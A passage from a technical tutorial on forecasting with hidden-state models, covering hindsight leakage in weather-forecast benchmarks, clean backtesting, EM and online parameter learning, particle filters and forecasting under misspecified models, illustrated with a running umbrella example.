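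*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such models, explains the difference in timing. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 and from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, so its state for midnight uses observations up to nine hours later. ECMWF's operational analysis, from which its live forecasts start, uses observations up to three hours later. ERA5 thus has six extra hours of data at midnight and noon. At 06:00 and 18:00 it has no extra data, because its window also ends three hours after the analysis time.

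The three hours in the operational system are legitimate, because the forecast labelled midnight comes out about six or seven hours after midnight. But they still shorten the horizon, and the nine hours in ERA5 shorten it further.

| Nominal lead time from midnight | Hours past the last observation, operational start | Hours past the last observation, ERA5 start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 | none: the target lies inside the window |
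| 12 hours | 9 | 3 |
| 24 hours | 21 | 15 |
| 5 days | 117 | 111 |

The starting state of a six-hour forecast from midnight already reflects observations made at 06:00, so the outcome itself leaks into the forecast, as in the umbrella example. Rasp and colleagues plot the errors of machine-learned models every six hours and find that the curves zigzag, which they attribute to the windows. From midnight to 06:00, a model only has to imitate the physical model inside ERA5. From 06:00 to noon, it also has to predict how a new window of observations will correct the physical model, which is harder.

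*Sonny-ENS* (2026) uses ERA5 states only at midnight and noon and moves forward in 12-hour steps, so every step crosses exactly one boundary between ERA5's assimilation windows. This makes all the steps alike, but the first state still uses observations from the following nine hours.

#### What the extra hours are worth

Google DeepMind, which developed the machine-learned model GraphCast, compared forecasts that started from ERA5 at different times of day. Rasp and colleagues report that the error differed by up to 5 per cent between forecasts whose starting states used data from up to nine hours after the start time and those whose starting states used data from up to three hours after.

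In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) ran FourCastNet 3, another machine-learned model, from ERA5 states. Forecasts started at midnight and noon were as accurate as forecasts started at 06:00 and 18:00 whose lead times were three to six hours shorter. As a control for the time of day itself, they also started FourCastNet 3 from the estimates of HealDA, a network that estimates the state of the atmosphere directly from observations and always uses three hours of later data. With these estimates, the time of day made little difference.

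Moving HealDA's 24-hour observation window back by three hours, so that it ended at the nominal start of the forecast, raised the average error score by about 3 per cent and reduced lead time by about three hours. This test isolates the effect of later data better than comparing times of day does, although the network was trained on the original window and might have adapted to the earlier one with more training.

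Six extra hours of data are therefore worth roughly three to six hours of lead time. Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour gain with a decade of traditional model development, so the later observations are worth roughly 1 to 2.5 years of development.

#### Does the advantage survive in live use?

If much of a model's score came from later observations, the model should do noticeably worse when it starts from an operational analysis. Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, each had very similar scores whether they started from ERA5 or from operational analyses. The GraphCast version had received extra training on operational data, but the Pangu-Weather version had not.

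*Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites several studies in which models did worse when started from operational analyses than their ERA5 scores had suggested. It also names a cause other than the loss of later observations. Operational analyses differ systematically from the ERA5 states on which the models trained, and small initial differences can grow as the forecast proceeds. A drop in accuracy can therefore reflect both the loss of later observations and unfamiliar input, and more training can correct only for the unfamiliar input.

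Testers can avoid the question by giving both models the same advantage. ECMWF has run its physical model from ERA5 states for past dates, and Google Research's *FAQ* for the benchmark calls these runs a like-for-like baseline for models that start from ERA5. Testers can also start forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00, as Gupta and colleagues do when they compare HealDA with ERA5. The most direct solution is to start from operational analyses. The benchmark's website now lists several models that do so, including FGN, which is first trained on ERA5, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

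The reference used to score a forecast can matter more than the initial state the forecast starts from. Gupta and colleagues scored the same humidity forecasts against ERA5 and then against HealDA's own, smoother analysis. Every system appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time with the second reference. Smooth references are easier to match. If both the forecast and the reference were always the long-run average, the error would be zero, but the forecast would be worthless. A proper score ranks forecasts fairly only if they are all scored against the same outcome.

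### A clean test

A fair test reproduces what the forecaster could have done at the time. The following steps cover each of the four routes.

1. **Fix the time of issue.** For every forecast, list the observations that had arrived by then, and count the horizon from the last one used.
2. **Use the data as they stood.** For US output, the Philadelphia Fed keeps the figures published in each quarter since 1965. Where no such archive exists, apply at least the usual publication delay and state that the figures are revised ones.
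3. **Fit and choose on earlier data only.** This includes the choice of model and of any settings. *Sonny-ENS*, for example, trains on 1979 to 2018, uses 2019 for every design decision and keeps 2020 and 2022 for the test.
4. **Run the filter forward and start from its last state.** Smoothing earlier states is harmless if it uses nothing from after the time of issue.
5. **Treat future inputs as unknown.** Use the weather forecast issued on the day instead of the weather that followed. *Sonny-ENS* needs future sea temperatures, so it assumes that today's departure from the seasonal average will persist.
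6. **Choose the outcome for scoring in advance, and use it for every method.** It may be a revised figure, because it plays no part in making the forecast.

A forecast test can go through the record in order and still use hindsight. A later version of *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2004) describes a common test that re-estimates the forecasting equation each quarter from past data, but uses past output gaps that were estimated from the full record. The equation's inputs therefore depend on data from after the forecast date.

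If the forecaster in the fourth step fits an equation to smoothed past gaps and then applies it to the newest gap, which is only filtered, the equation is fitted to more accurate data than it is applied to. Orphanides and van Norden used smoothed gaps in this way because practitioners do. In a limited check, using filtered gaps instead gave much the same forecast accuracy, but the choice may matter more in other applications.

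The sixth step matters because "final" figures keep changing. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* re-examines a finding that the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. The improvement is much smaller when the estimates are compared with a later final version, which includes revisions made after the global financial crisis.

An analyst can measure how much one route for hindsight contributes by adding it to a clean test and changing nothing else. The 2004 study does this for smoothing by comparing forecasts from smoothed gaps with forecasts from filtered gaps, using the same data and gap-model parameters for both. Neither set of forecasts could have been made at the time, but the difference between them shows what smoothing adds.

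Most leaks show up when you delete everything after the time of issue, run the whole program again and compare the forecasts, which should be identical. For the guard, a record that ends on day 2 gives "no umbrella" a probability of 0.343, so a program that returns 0.366 from the longer record is using the observation from day 3.

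## Unknown parameters and the indirect use of smoothing

So far the guard has known that the weather changes with probability 0.3. Most forecasters have to learn such parameters from the same record they use to estimate the state, which makes past states relevant again.

Suppose the guard doesn't know the model's parameter, the chance that the weather changes overnight, except that it is either 0.1 or 0.3, and considers the two equally likely. A colleague then reveals the true weather for days 0 to 3. If the sequence was rain, rain, rain, dry, the weather changed on one night out of three. The probability that the parameter is 0.3 rises to 0.645, and the probability of rain on day 4 is 0.229. If the sequence was rain, dry, rain, dry, the weather changed every night. The probability that the parameter is 0.3 then rises to 0.964, and the probability of rain on day 4 is 0.293. Day 3 is dry in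 both cases, so a guard who knew the parameter would make the same forecast in both. This guard's forecasts differ because past states are evidence about the parameter, which affects future weather.

Nobody gives the guard such a report, but the guard can learn the parameter from smoothed estimates of the past weather. Smoothing then affects the forecast indirectly, by changing the transition and observation rules.

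### Expectation-maximisation

If the weather were visible, the guard could estimate the chance of a change by counting the nights on which it changed and dividing by the number of nights. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) replaces the unknown count with an expected count. For hidden Markov models it is also known as the Baum–Welch algorithm, after Leonard Baum and Lloyd Welch. It repeats two steps:

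1. **Expectation.** Using the current parameter values, run the forward and backward passes and compute the expected counts.
2. **Maximisation.** Choose the parameter values that would fit best if the expected counts were real ones.

A change involves two successive days, so the guard needs the smoothed probability of each pair of states:

p(x_t, x_t+1 | y_1:T) ∝ p(x_t | y_1:t) × p(x_t+1 | x_t) × p(y_t+1 | x_t+1) × b_t+1(x_t+1),

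where b is the factor from the backward pass. For rain on both day 1 and day 2, the product is 0.818 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.310 = 0.160. The products for the four pairs add up to 0.219, so the probability is 0.730.

| Days | Rain, rain | Rain, dry | Dry, rain | Dry, dry | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.603 | 0.041 | 0.259 | 0.097 | 0.300 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.730 | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.202 |
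| 2 and 3 | 0.180 | 0.619 | 0.010 | 0.191 | 0.629 |

As with the count of rainy days, single-day probabilities are not enough. They would give a 0.283 chance of a change between days 1 and 2, when the correct value is 0.202.

The expected number of changes is 0.300 + 0.202 + 0.629 = 1.131. Dividing by three nights gives a new estimate of 0.377, and the guard repeats both steps with this value.

| Round | Chance of a change | Likelihood of the three observations |
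|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.1204 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.1290 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.1332 |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.1351 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.1360 |
| Limit | 0.545 | 0.1367 |

The guard can learn the observation rule in the same way, and needs only the single-day probabilities to do so. The expected number of rainy days is 1.852, and the expected number of rainy days with an umbrella is 1.661. The first round therefore changes the probability of an umbrella in rain from 0.9 to 0.897.

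No round of EM can lower the likelihood. The expectation step constructs a function of the parameters that never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current values. Any increase in this function therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. However, EM can stop at a local maximum, and it can be slow. In the example, the guard saw nothing on day 0, so the expected count for the first night always equals the current estimate, which slows EM down.

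A guard might skip the backward pass by using, for each pair of days, only the observations up to the second day. The chance of a change between days 1 and 2 would then be 0.154 instead of 0.202, and the rounds would settle at 0.566 instead of 0.545. With a very long record and a correct model, this shortcut could also settle at the true value, because filtered probabilities are right on average. But it ignores later observations and no longer guarantees that each round improves the likelihood.

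### Smoothed sums in a forward pass

Standard EM goes through the entire record in every round, which is too much computation for an online forecaster to repeat after each observation. *Online EM Algorithm for Hidden Markov Models* (Cappé, 2009) avoids this by using a forward-only recursion to compute the smoothed sums.

For each possible state today, the program stores the expected count so far *given that today's state is that one*. Call this A_t(x_t). The next value is

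A_t+1(x_t+1) = Σ p(x_t | x_t+1, y_1:t) × [A_t(x_t) + d(x_t, x_t+1)], summing over x_t,

where d is 1 if the two states differ and 0 if they are the same. The first factor is the probability of yesterday's state given today's. It is proportional to the filtered probability of yesterday's state times the transition probability, so it needs no stored observations. To get the overall expected count, the program averages A over today's filtered distribution.

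| Day | Expected changes if today is rainy | Expected changes if today is dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.959 | 0.454 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 1.286 | 1.131 |

The final average is 1.131, the same as the backward pass gave. From day 2 to day 3 the average rises by 0.677. The latest night accounts for 0.629 of this. The other 0.048 comes from smoothing the night before, which the recursion revises from 0.154 to 0.202 without a backward pass.

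The online version of EM updates the parameters after every observation, so the stored sums are no longer exact because they include contributions computed with older, less accurate parameters. Cappé reduces the influence of these older contributions by multiplying them by 1 − γ_n and giving the newest contribution a weight of γ_n. Setting γ_n = 1/n weights all observations equally, but it made the results depend too much on the initial guess. Cappé recommends a weight that shrinks more slowly, such as n^−0.6.

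Cappé tested the method on 100 simulated series from a two-state model. The states had means of 0 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, so even a filter with the true parameters picked the wrong state about 10 per cent of the time. With 500 or 2,000 observations, 50 rounds of ordinary EM gave better estimates. With 8,000 or more, the online method was preferable, although its estimates varied somewhat more. Fifty rounds were not enough for ordinary EM to converge fully, so using longer series made its estimates more consistent from one series to another but no closer to the true values.

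With K states, using the recursion to learn every entry of the transition table takes about K⁴ operations per observation, which is 16 for two states and 10,000 for ten. It takes fewer operations if a few parameters determine the whole table, as in the guard's model. Cappé did not prove that the algorithm converges, and Kantas, Doucet and colleagues still described this as an open problem in *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (2014). For models that need particles, Olsson and Westerborn developed a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of particles, in *An efficient particle-based online EM algorithm for general state-space models* (2015).

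### Learning by improving the forecasts

Since the likelihood is the product of the one-step forecast probabilities, a forecaster can also find the maximum-likelihood parameters with the filter alone. With c as the chance of a change, the guard's three forecasts multiply to

0.0565 + 0.294c − 0.2695c²,

which is largest at c = 0.545, the value that EM approaches.

With one or two parameters, a program can run the filter for a grid of values and keep the best. With ten parameters and ten values each, it would need ten billion runs. Programs therefore usually follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest. Fisher's identity expresses this gradient as a smoothed average:

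∇ log p(y_1:T | θ) = Σ p(x_0:T | y_1:T, θ) × ∇ log p(x_0:T, y_1:T | θ), summing over all state histories,

where θ stands for the parameters. The proof takes one line. The left side equals ∇p(y_1:T | θ) / p(y_1:T | θ), and writing the numerator as a sum over histories gives the right side.

For the guard, a history with N changes in three nights contributes N ln c + (3 − N) ln(1 − c) to the log-probability. By Fisher's identity, the slope at c = 0.3 is therefore the expected number of changes divided by 0.3, minus the expected number of nights without a change divided by 0.7:

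1.131 / 0.3 − 1.869 / 0.7 = 1.098.

Differentiating the three log scores separately gives 0 for day 1, −0.697 for day 2 and 1.795 for day 3, which also add up to 1.098. A higher chance of a change would have made the second umbrella, on day 2, harder to forecast and the missing umbrella, on day 3, easier. So a program that adjusts parameters to improve its past forecasts is computing a smoothed average, even if it has no separate smoothing step. The first round of EM also moves in the direction of this gradient, and its step from 0.300 to 0.377 is 1.098 × c(1 − c)/3.

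An online version adjusts the parameters slightly after each observation, in the direction that would have made that observation more probable. Computing the exact gradient at the new parameter values would require rerunning the filter from the start, so the usual algorithm reuses quantities it computed with earlier values. Kantas and colleagues report that, for finite-state models under regularity conditions, this still converges to a local maximum of the long-run average log-likelihood.

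### Averaging over the parameters

EM and gradient methods produce a single value for each parameter, and a plug-in forecast treats it as certain. The alternative is to average over every value that remains plausible:

p(B | y_1:t) = Σ p(B | x_t, θ) p(x_t, θ | y_1:t), summing over x_t and θ,

where B is again any future event. This is the earlier argument for filtering with the state enlarged to include the parameters, so the joint filtered distribution of state and parameters is enough for forecasting.

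If the chance of a change is either 0.1 or 0.3, the guard can run one filter for each value. The two likelihoods are 0.083 and 0.120, which lead to this joint distribution on day 3.

| Chance of a change | Rain today | Dry today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.242 | 0.409 |
| 0.3 | 0.113 | 0.479 | 0.591 |

The probability of rain on day 4 is 0.397. To calculate it, the guard needs the joint table of today's weather and the parameter, not just the totals. If changes are rare, the rain is more likely to have continued overnight, despite the missing umbrella. Treating today's weather and the parameter as independent would lower the forecast to 0.376.

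Parameter uncertainty matters more when a forecast depends on many steps. The probability that the weather stays the same for the next ten nights is 0.349 if the chance of a change is 0.1 and 0.028 if it is 0.3. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the totals in the table, is 0.159. A plug-in forecast gives 0.028 if it uses the more likely chance of a change and 0.085 if it uses the weighted mean of the two chances.

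Averaging also shows how little the guard can learn from three mornings. A guard who initially considered every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely would now have a distribution with mean 0.518 and standard deviation 0.26, down from 0.29 before any data arrived. EM's single estimate of 0.545 doesn't include this uncertainty.

With more data the uncertainty shrinks, and plug-in forecasts usually become adequate. De Castro, Gassiat and Le Corff (2018), in *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions*, prove that for finite-state models in which every transition is possible, the error in the filter is at most a constant times the error in the parameters, however long the filter runs. This bound can be very loose. If the guard uses 0.31 instead of 0.3, the bound on the error in the probability of rain is more than 0.7, but the actual error on day 3 would be 0.006.

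Jacob shows averaged forecasts for a simulated year of daily plankton measurements, using a model with five unknown parameters. The 80 per cent prediction regions, which accounted for parameter uncertainty, missed 77 of the 365 observations, or 21 per cent. This is close to the intended 20 per cent, but the test is easy because the data came from the same model.

### Why particles struggle with a constant

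Running one filter per candidate value is practical for one or two parameters. For more, an alternative is to give each particle its own parameter values and run an ordinary particle filter on the enlarged state. Because the parameters are constant, the "move" step gives each particle a new state but leaves its parameters unchanged, so the filter can only use the parameter values it drew at the start.

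Each resampling step then removes some of these values. With 1,000 particles and equal weights, random resampling leaves about 632 distinct values after one step and about 20 after a hundred. Unequal weights remove them faster. Eventually every particle has the same parameters, and the filter's output shows no uncertainty about them, whether or not they are accurate.

The enlarged chain is reducible, like the guard's permanently wet or dry climate, so old observations remain informative about the parameters. But the particle filter's random errors about the parameters also persist, whereas errors about a changing state usually fade.

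Several remedies exist, each with a cost:

- **Adding noise.** The program shifts each parameter value slightly at every step. This restores variety, but *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) warns that the shifts can accumulate and make the parameters seem much more uncertain than they are.
- **Redrawing the parameters.** The program draws new values that fit each particle's history of states. Those histories come from the same few ancestors, so the problem returns in another form.
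- **Nested filters.** The method SMC² runs a complete particle filter for each of many parameter values and occasionally reprocesses the whole record to refresh them. Jacob used it for the plankton example, with 1,024 parameter values and 1,024 particles for each. It took about 50 minutes on an eight-core desktop computer. To keep the same accuracy on a record twice as long, it would need about four times the computation.

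Jacob wrote that no method could yet average over parameters in general hidden Markov models both online and exactly, in the sense that the error vanishes as the number of particles grows. Online maximum likelihood avoids the problem by keeping only one value for each parameter, but its forecast is then a plug-in forecast. *Forward Smoothing using Sequential Monte Carlo* (2010) presents this method as an alternative for this reason.

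Models with more structure allow a compromise. *A Predictive View on Streaming Hidden Markov Models* (Duran-Martin, 2026) describes a method that keeps only the most probable histories of the state and, for each one, an exact distribution for the unknown mean of every regime. On simulated data with three regimes and known transition probabilities, the method's average absolute forecast error was 0.8 with two histories, compared with 0.9 for online EM and 1.0 for a particle filter with two particles. Particle filters normally use far more than two particles, so the comparison with online EM is more informative.

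### Learning how fast tennis players change

In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) forecast the results of sports matches. The hidden state is each player's current skill, and the observations are wins, losses and draws. For women's professional tennis, which has no draws, the models' two unknown parameters are how much new players differ in skill and how fast skills change. Duffield and colleagues learned these parameters from matches played from 2019 to 2021, using EM for most of the methods. They then fixed the parameters and forecast the 2022 matches with the filter alone.

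Two of the methods use the same model but approximate each player's skill differently. TrueSkill2, a rating system for online games, uses a Gaussian distribution, and the other method uses particles. EM with particles found the parameter values with the highest likelihood, but EM with TrueSkill2's approximation did not. The table gives the average log scores; for comparison, always forecasting 0.5 would score −0.693.

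| Method | 2019–2021 (training) | 2022 (test) |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSkill2 | −0.650 | −0.668 |
| Particle filter | −0.640 | −0.639 |
| Extended Kalman filter | −0.640 | −0.635 |
| Elo | −0.640 | −0.636 |

In the test year, the particle filter's advantage over a coin toss was about twice TrueSkill2's. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the poorly learned parameters were the cause, but they did not test this by giving both methods the same parameters. TrueSkill2 also uses its approximation when it filters, which could have hurt its forecasts directly. This is less likely because the extended Kalman filter, which also represents skills by Gaussian distributions, had the best score of the four methods, though its model and approximation differ slightly from TrueSkill2's. In football and chess, TrueSkill2 scored about as well as the particle filter.

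Elo, the simple rating system best known from chess, has no model of uncertainty and no smoother, yet it matched the better methods in tennis once its two settings were chosen by grid search. Good parameters therefore seem to have mattered here, but they could be found without smoothing. Smoothing becomes more useful as the number of parameters grows and a grid search becomes impractical.

### Smoothing up to the present

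An online forecaster may smooth past data as often as is useful for learning the model's parameters, as long as it uses only observations that have already arrived. On day 3 the guard can smooth days 0 to 2, raise the estimated chance of a change in the weather from 0.300 to 0.377, and rerun the filter with the new value. The filtered probability of rain on day 3 then falls from 0.191 to 0.152, and the prediction for day 4 rises from 0.376 to 0.414. The forecast still starts from the filtered distribution. Using 0.377 in a forecast dated day 2 would be hindsight, because the estimate depends partly on the missing umbrella on day 3.

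If the guard applied the new value to the old filtered probability without running the filter again, the prediction for day 4 would be 0.424 instead of 0.414. Cappé's algorithm allows this kind of mismatch to avoid going back over the data. The mismatch shrinks as the parameters settle, and the effect of the old values soon fades if the filter is stable.

Learning can also follow a slower schedule than forecasting. A utility could update its filter every half-hour and refit the parameters once a week, using all the data collected so far. No forecast then has to wait for the smoother to finish, and if the parameters change little in a week, the delay in refitting hardly affects forecast accuracy.

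## Forecasting when the model is wrong or the state is left out

Learning the parameters cannot correct a model that is wrong for every choice of parameters. Models are often wrong in this way. In the umbrella example, real weather has more than two values, and directors sometimes forget their umbrellas. The estimates that best describe the hidden state may then differ from those that give the best forecasts, so some statisticians conclude that a forecaster should target the forecast distribution itself and treat the state as optional.

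### Good forecasts from a wrong state

Suppose that each day is rainy or dry with probability 0.5, whatever the weather was the day before. On half of the mornings, chosen at random, the director takes an umbrella exactly when it is raining. On the other mornings, the director repeats the previous day's choice. The guard, who knows none of this, uses a model with a chance c that the weather changes overnight and a probability q that the umbrella matches the weather, and learns both from a very long record.

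In this record, the director does the same as the day before with probability 0.75. The guard's model reproduces that pattern exactly if c = 0.25 and q = 1, so maximum likelihood leads to these values. The guard's forecasts of umbrellas are then as good as they can be. But the guard is certain that it is raining whenever there is an umbrella and dry whenever there is none, and is wrong one day in four.

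The values c = 0.5 and q = 0.75 describe the weather correctly. With them, the guard gives the weather a 0.75 chance of matching the umbrella, which is right on average, but forecasts an umbrella with probability 0.5 every morning. These forecasts have an average log score of −0.693, compared with −0.562 for the values that describe the weather incorrectly. The model doesn't include the director's habit, so it can represent runs of umbrellas only as runs of rain.

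A better state estimate can make the forecast worse. In the noisy random walk, suppose the instrument reads 3 too high and the model does not allow for this. The filter's mean settles about 3 above the true state. Its forecasts of the next reading are as accurate as they would be without this error, with an average squared error of 2.62, because the instrument will read 3 too high again. Someone who put the true state into the same model would forecast 3 too low on average, and the average squared error would be 2 + 9 = 11.

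The remedy in both cases is a better model that includes the director's last choice or the instrument's offset in its state. Without such a model, a forecaster who needs only the next reading is better off not correcting the state estimate, even though it is wrong.

### One model for all horizons, or one for each

A wrong model that forecasts well one step ahead may do badly at longer horizons. An *iterated* forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly, as the predict step does. A *direct* forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, fitted to predict that many steps ahead.

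In the stationary model from the discussion of horizons, each step multiplies the state by 0.8 and adds noise. A forecaster who ignores the hidden state might predict each reading as a multiple of the latest one. The best multiple for one step is 0.588, so iterating over five steps gives 0.588⁵ = 0.070, whereas fitting the five-step forecast directly gives a multiple of 0.241. The iterated multiple is smaller because measurement error reduces the correlation between two readings by the same factor however far apart they are, and iteration applies that factor five times instead of once.

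| Steps ahead | Squared error, correct filter | Squared error, direct | Squared error, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.67 |

The filter is also an iterated method, and it has the lowest error at every horizon because its model is correct. When the model is wrong and data are unlimited, the direct forecast is at least as good as the iterated one. When data are limited, the direct forecast has the disadvantage that its coefficients are estimated less precisely.

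Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, measured which effect is larger in practice, using 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. They predicted each series from its own recent values, refitting every month on past data only. The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's, so numbers below 1 favour the direct method.

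| Series | Past values used | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts were clearly more accurate than iterated ones only for prices, wages and money, and only when the models used few past values. With twelve past values, the iterated forecasts were about as accurate. For most series, estimation error mattered more than errors in the model, especially at the longest horizon. Many economists had expected the opposite on theoretical grounds, because models with few past values are unlikely to be correct.

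Marcellino and colleagues attribute the exception to past values losing their usefulness slowly. A hidden level observed with a lot of noise produces the same pattern. Forecasting such a series well requires averaging many old readings, which a model with four past values can't do. A Kalman filter does it with a single gain, so leaving out the state can cause the iterated forecast to fail.

Later work found that neither iterated nor direct forecasts are better in general. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, conclude from theory and simulations that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong. They also went back to the 170 series and found that adding information from other series improved many of the forecasts, especially at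 short horizons.

*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and Abdallah, 2025) shows that the usual rule that iterated forecasts have more bias and less variance than direct ones can fail for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Applying a nonlinear function several times can produce shapes that one application cannot, so iteration may reduce the bias. It may also magnify errors in the fitted parameters.

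Direct models have another drawback, which these comparisons of accuracy do not measure: they give no joint distribution for the whole path.

### Keeping the most probable histories

Duran-Martin keeps the hidden state but judges the approximation to it only by the resulting forecast. The method is for data that switch between K regimes, where the forecaster knows the transition probabilities but has to learn what each regime's observations look like.

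In an ordinary model with known parameters, the number of possible histories also grows exponentially, but the filter needs only K probabilities because it can merge all the histories that end in the same state, which imply the same future. Merging fails when the parameters must be learned from the readings, because the estimates then depend on the history. Suppose the readings so far are 1, 5 and 2, and that two histories both end in regime A. In one, all three readings come from A and average 2.67, while in the other only the first and last do, and they average 1.5. The two histories therefore lead to different forecasts for the next reading from regime A. With three regimes, there are more than three billion possible histories after 20 readings.

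The program keeps only S of them. For each new reading, it does the following:

1. It extends every history in K ways, one for each regime the reading could have come from.
2. It multiplies each history's weight by the transition probability and by the probability that this history had given to the reading.
3. It keeps the S heaviest histories and rescales their weights to add up to one.
4. It updates what each remaining history has learned about the regime it assigned the reading to.

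This is *beam search*, a long-established shortcut for finding likely paths. The forecast is a weighted average over the paths kept, whereas the Viterbi algorithm returns only one.

#### What the discarded histories cost

To measure the loss, let p be the forecast from all histories and q the forecast from the kept ones. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(p‖q), is the average log score lost by forecasting q when outcomes follow p. Duran-Martin proves that

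KL(p‖q) ≤ ln(1 + δC),

where δ is the total weight of the discarded histories, and C is a limit on how much their forecast differs from that of the kept ones (measured by the chi-squared divergence).

For example, suppose the kept histories give an umbrella probability of 0.3 and the discarded ones, with a total weight of 0.1, give 0.6. The smallest possible C is 0.43, so the bound is 0.042, while the actual loss is 0.002. The last step of the proof loosens the bound unnecessarily, since the line before it simplifies to ln(1 + δ²C), which is 0.004 here.

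Keeping the heaviest histories minimizes δ and therefore the bound, if C is treated as the same for every selection, but it may not give the best forecast. Suppose three histories have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and give an umbrella probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95. The full forecast is 0.6125. Keeping the two heaviest histories gives 0.5, a loss of 0.026. Keeping the first and third gives 0.673, a loss of 0.008, which is smaller because the second history gives the same probability as the first.

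The same example contradicts the theorem's further claim that, once the histories are chosen, rescaling their weights in proportion gives the best forecast. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the first and third histories would reproduce 0.6125 exactly. The proof fails because it drops a term that involves the discarded histories. Proportional weights are still reasonable in practice, since a program can no longer compute the forecast from a history it has discarded.

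The bound applies to a single step with exact weights. A running program computes its weights from the histories it kept at earlier steps, and it cannot recover a history it has dropped, even if later readings would have raised that history's weight.

In the simulation mentioned earlier, beam search with two histories forecast better than online EM and a two-particle filter, and keeping more than five histories helped little. The particle filter needed more particles to come close. Online EM was the fastest, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 0.10 for beam search and 0.26 for the particle filter. The data came from the assumed model, with only the regimes' means unknown, so the experiment shows that a few histories can stand in for all of them but not how well the method works when the model is wrong.

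#### Outliers

*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that does address one kind of wrong model. It lets the number of regimes grow as the data require. In such a model, one faulty reading can distort what the program has learned about a regime and spoil later forecasts, or can make the program create a regime that does not exist.

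Their first remedy is to give less weight to readings that are far from their forecasts. If a reading differs from its forecast by r standard deviations of the measurement noise, the filter divides the noise variance for that reading by w = 1/(1 + r²/k²), where k is a chosen threshold. In the noisy random walk, a reading of 30 when the forecast is 10 would normally move the mean by more than 12. With k = 2, w is 1/101, so the filter uses a noise variance of 101 instead of 1 and moves the mean by only 0.3.

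This alone does not prevent false regimes. Yiu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently extreme reading still makes a new regime look more probable than any existing one, so their program changes regime only after evaluating a batch of readings together. On order-book data from a financial market, hourly electricity demand and simulated data, the combined method reduced one-step forecast errors by up to 67 per cent compared with other online Bayesian methods. However, batching delays the detection of real changes, and the delay grows with the size of the batch.

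### Scoring the average instead of averaging the scores

Averaging over the parameters does not protect a forecaster from a wrong model for long. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule usually puts nearly all the weight on the parameter value with the best average log score, even if every value describes the data badly.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the quantity that the weights are supposed to maximise. Let Q(θ) be the weight on parameter value θ. Apart from a penalty for departing from the prior, Bayes' rule chooses the weights that maximise

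Σ_i Σ_θ Q(θ) ln p(y_i | θ),

which is the average of the individual scores. The new method instead maximises

Σ_i ln [Σ_θ Q(θ) p(y_i | θ)],

which is the score of the averaged forecast. If some value of θ is exactly right, both put all the weight on it in the end. If none is, the second can keep the weight spread over several values however much data arrives.

Suppose half of the readings come from a bell curve centred on −2 and half from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The forecaster's model allows only a single bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown centre. Under Bayes' rule, the estimated centre converges to 0, where readings are rare, and the average log score is −3.42. The new method can put half of the weight on −2 and half on 2. This matches the true distribution and gives an average log score of about −2.05.

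The two groups could come from a hidden regime that lasts for many steps. The new equal weights correct the long-run distribution, but in that case they would ignore the latest readings, which show which regime is current. A hidden Markov model would use those readings through filtering, and its score would approach −1.42 as the regimes became longer.

They are also awkward to use online because, as McLatchie and colleagues note, no simple rule updates the weights from the old weights and the new observation alone. A follow-up, *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026), derives an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any point, so many more Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can be used. But those methods normally go over the whole data set, which is why Launay and colleagues rejected them for forecasting electricity demand.

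### Forecasts in place of states

A forecaster can also leave out the hidden state completely by using a *predictive state representation*, which stores forecasts of future observations instead of a filter's probabilities of hidden states.

For the guard, one forecast is enough. Let u be the probability of an umbrella tomorrow. After seeing what the director does, the guard replaces it as follows:

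- after an umbrella, new u = (0.77u − 0.072) / u;
- after no umbrella, new u = (0.402 − 0.37u) / (1 − u).

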